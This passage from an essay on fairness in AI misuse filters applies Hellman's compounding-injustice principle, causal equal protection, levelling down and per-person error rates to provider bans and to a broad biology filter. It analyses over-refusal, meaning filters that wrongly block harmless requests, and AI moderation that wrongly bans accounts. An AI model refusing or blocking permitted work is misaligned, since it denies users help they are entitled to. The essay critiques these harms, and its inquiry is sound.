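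In one of Hellman's examples, Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because she went to an unjustly underfunded school. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills makes the harm of her schooling worse. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, which means deepening the harm of an earlier injustice by basing a decision on that injustice or its immediate effects. The employer did not cause the injustice but has a significant moral reason not to add to it. Other reasons can outweigh this one. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's behaviour stems from having been abused.

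Suppose employers shut members of a minority out of lawful work, and some of those shut out turn to online fraud. The minority then sends three times as many requests for phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords, as other users do. A filter that refuses these requests responds to an effect of the injustice. But users have no right to this help, and providing it would harm the people who receive the messages. A permanent ban is harder to justify, because a banned user may need the service to apply for jobs. Hellman's principle therefore gives the provider more reason to soften the penalty than to allow the request.

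Di Bello and colleagues say that a classification is fair if the diagnostic evidence tracks the facts without bias, even if racist disinvestment helped cause the crime. They would direct the complaint to society and its politics, which are responsible for the wrong of disinvestment. The same defence could apply to a filter that reads the phishing request itself.

They do not accept this defence for predictive evidence such as low income, because they think a system's designers have a responsibility to take society's injustices into account. The defence also covers only the classification, and a provider with an accurate flag still has to decide how to treat the user.

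Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) address that decision in *Evidence Without Injustice* by comparing two systems that both send more police to minority neighbourhoods. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other uses evenly distributed cameras to find suspects after someone reports a crime. Hellman's principle applies to both, since injustice helped concentrate crime in those neighbourhoods, but relying on the cameras seems less unfair.

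Loi and colleagues suggest asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Cameras would still record offenders. Historical records would usually be a poor guide without the segregation and poverty that concentrated crime, although they would still show that pickpockets work in busy stations. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about punishing people on evidence that fails this test. They also think failing it strengthens the case for using such evidence to help people, for example by improving street lighting in the neighbourhoods concerned.

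The text of a phishing request passes the test. Suppose, however, that scammers often take over accounts in a poor district because discrimination has left its residents with old, insecure phones. The district is then a useful warning sign only because of an injustice. The provider should hesitate to ban accounts on that basis, but it could help residents secure their accounts.

Evidence whose link to misuse doesn't depend on injustice can still violate causal equal protection. Scammers run many accounts from one device, and would in a just society too. But poor families also share devices. If discrimination keeps an ethnic group poor, a filter that counts a shared device against users will wrongly flag more of that group's harmless members. The provider needs to check both whether the evidence depends on injustice and whether it spreads the risk of error unequally.

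Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off explains our intuitions better than Hellman's principle against compounding injustice. The two duties differ when a filter's mistake has nothing to do with the injustice. If a software fault closes a refugee's account, the provider has not acted on any effect of the refugee's mistreatment, so Hellman's principle does not apply, but Lippert-Rasmussen's duty does. Benjamin Eidelson's idea of patterned inequality does not require a past injustice. As *Algorithmic Pluralism* describes it, a severe enough pattern of unequal opportunity is a moral concern whatever its origin. Bans that fell overwhelmingly on one group could be such a pattern, even if each ban were correct.

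### Equality at everyone's expense

A provider can also make risks equal without helping anyone. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of one group's harmless requests and 2% of another's, and retraining will take months. The provider could randomly flag more of the first group's requests until its rate of false flags reaches 2%. This would cause 1,000 more false flags for every 100,000 harmless requests from that group. Nobody in the second group would benefit, yet the filter would satisfy causal equal protection's condition for harmless requests.

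Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that many methods for making algorithms fairer do it. They object that levelling down needlessly harms the better-off group, undermines solidarity and can stigmatise the people it was meant to help. In the example, users in the first group might well blame the second for their extra flags.

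Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which set a minimum standard for every group. For instance, a provider could require a false positive rate of at most 1.5% in each group. It would then have to improve the filter for the second group and would gain nothing by making it worse for the first. However, rates of 0.1% and 1.4% would also meet this standard, even though one is 14 times the other. The provider should therefore keep trying to narrow the gap, but normally only by lowering the higher risk.

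Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's principle of predictive parity, which Loi and colleagues discuss, would require still more. Under this principle, an algorithm is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. Suppose both groups have a false positive rate of 1%, and an easy change would halve the disadvantaged group's rate without affecting anyone else. The provider should make the change, even though it would end the equality. Under a strict reading of causal equal protection, the result would be unfair to the advantaged group, which seems a good reason to read the principle less strictly.

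Comparing groups can also miss a wrong that the provider does to everyone. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that nearly all fairness criteria for algorithms are comparative, so they overlook decisions that ignore what an individual has a right to or deserves. If a provider deletes innocent people's files without letting them appeal, it wrongs them even if it treats every group the same.

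### Equal rates and unequal burdens

A small risk per request can become a large risk per person. If *f* is the risk of a false flag on each harmless request and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 requests, a 0.1% risk of error per request becomes about a 63% risk of at least one error, and a 0.2% risk becomes about 86%. The gap grows from 0.1 to 23 percentage points. Errors cluster in practice, so the real chances would vary widely between users.

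Burdens can be unequal even if the risk per request is the same. Suppose the risk is 0.1% for everyone, but immigrants send 2,000 requests each and other users send 1,000, because immigrants also use the service to translate letters from schools and government offices. The chance of at least one false flag is again about 86% for an immigrant and 63% for another user. If being an immigrant causes the heavier use, the filter satisfies causal equal protection per request but violates it per person.

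Whether to measure the risk of error per request or per person depends on the penalty. If each flag only weakens one answer, immigrants have the same share of their answers weakened as everyone else, and counting by request seems fair. If a single flag can close an account, the risk per person matters more, because one mistake can take away all later answers too.

The same penalty can also harm some people much more than others. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and rejected her appeal a week later. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained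 to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's staff, but made no progress until *The New York Times* intervened.

Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Fewer mistakes are welcome, but the figure doesn't measure how much each mistake harms the person affected. Losing an account can threaten the income of someone who earns a living through it, but not of someone who only keeps holiday photographs there. Most people also can't get a newspaper to take up their case.

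Verification can widen such differences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and offers looser ones to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations what controls they have against misuse by insiders and whether they have named someone to oversee access. Organisations must also cover certain third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. Anthropic offers labs a team plan for scientists, but the applicant must be a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution.

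These conditions may be reasonable, since somebody has to be accountable for dangerous work. But a large university has lawyers and compliance staff, and a community laboratory may have neither. Two biologists with the same risk of a false flag can face very different burdens because only one can get permission to work without the standard filter.

The provider's defence also leaves out the victims of misuse that the filter misses. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers scams and surveillance as well as biological misuse. Suppose a filter misses 20% of requests for help with scams, whoever sends them, and three-quarters of the missed scams target recent immigrants. The senders face equal risks of error, but immigrants suffer most of the harm. Women are similarly harmed when a model misses hateful statements about them. Catching more of these scams may require a lower threshold and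 more false flags for everyone, a change that equal risk neither requires nor forbids.

### When a missed breach could be catastrophic

Di Bello and colleagues treat causal equal protection as a *pro tanto* principle, so a grave enough danger could outweigh it. The broad biology filter that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 is a good test case, because the company accepted many false flags to avoid a possible catastrophe.

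The danger of a catastrophe can justify a broad filter without justifying every inequality the filter causes. Suppose schooling leads members of one group to ask about biology in 10% of their harmless requests, compared with 5% in another group. A filter that blocks 95% of biology questions would wrongly flag 9.5% of the first group's harmless requests and 4.75% of the second's. If retraining removed 85% of these false flags, matching Anthropic's reduction in its biology fallbacks, the rates would fall to about 1.4% and 0.7%. The first group would still face twice the risk, but the gap would shrink from 4.75 percentage points to about 0.7.

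To justify the larger gap, even temporarily, a provider would have to show several things.

- The danger is real. Anthropic says its tests found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities not available elsewhere. It also cites an assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes.
- The breadth of the filter reduces the danger. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. That is a good reason to block technical questions that look harmless, but a weaker one to block questions about lab results.
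- No better option was available. Delaying the whole release would have levelled down, since biologists would still have lacked the new model's help with biology and everyone else would have lost access too.
- The provider is measuring who bears the burden and reducing it. Anthropic replaced the filter about two months after launch, but it reported the improvement only for all users combined.

A provider also needs at least a rough estimate of how much the filter reduces the risk. Suppose it blocks 10 million extra harmless questions and lowers the probability of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000, which saves an expected 10 lives. If the weaker model's answer led to a death in one of every million blocked questions, the filter would also cause 10 deaths. Both estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so catastrophic stakes alone don't show that the filter would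 save lives overall.

Past cases provide only limited evidence for such an estimate. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not determine whether the research it shut down was legitimate or nefarious. The company may have been right to stop it anyway, but a provider that can't tell how many of its blocks stopped an attacker should not treat every block as proof that the filter works.

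### A firm constraint or one consideration among several

The best reason to treat equal risk as a firm constraint is that small groups lose when a provider adds up harms and benefits across all users. Suppose a group makes up 1% of users and its risk of a false flag rises from 1% to 3%. If everyone sends the same number of harmless requests, the overall false positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.02%. Almost any gain in safety would outweigh that increase, however badly it affected the group. The provider would also do this weighing itself, and it has a commercial interest in releasing its model and would rely on evidence about the danger that outsiders often cannot check. Courts do not accept weaker proof against one ethnic group even when a crime is especially terrible, and a firm constraint would hold providers to the same principle.

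However, no real filter gives every group exactly the same risk, so a firm constraint would prohibit all filters unless it allowed some tolerance, and choosing the tolerance already requires weighing fairness against safety. The constraint also permits levelling down, where groups are made equal by raising the risk for the better-off group. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that one prominent causal definition of fairness would force a college to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. Causal equal protection is a different definition and allows decisions to follow true status, but the result is still a reason to be careful about making an attractive idea an absolute rule. Members of the disadvantaged group could also die in an engineered pandemic, so they might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of getting a weaker answer if that made such a pandemic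 less likely.

The case for weighing is stronger for fallbacks because the penalty is mild, a dangerous answer can't be taken back, and the provider can be required to justify any gap it leaves. For permanent bans, equal risk should be close to a firm constraint, with a small tolerance that the provider sets in advance. Blocking the request already withholds the dangerous answer, and a temporary suspension can prevent further attempts while a person reviews the case. The provider therefore gives up little safety by waiting for that review before it closes the account.
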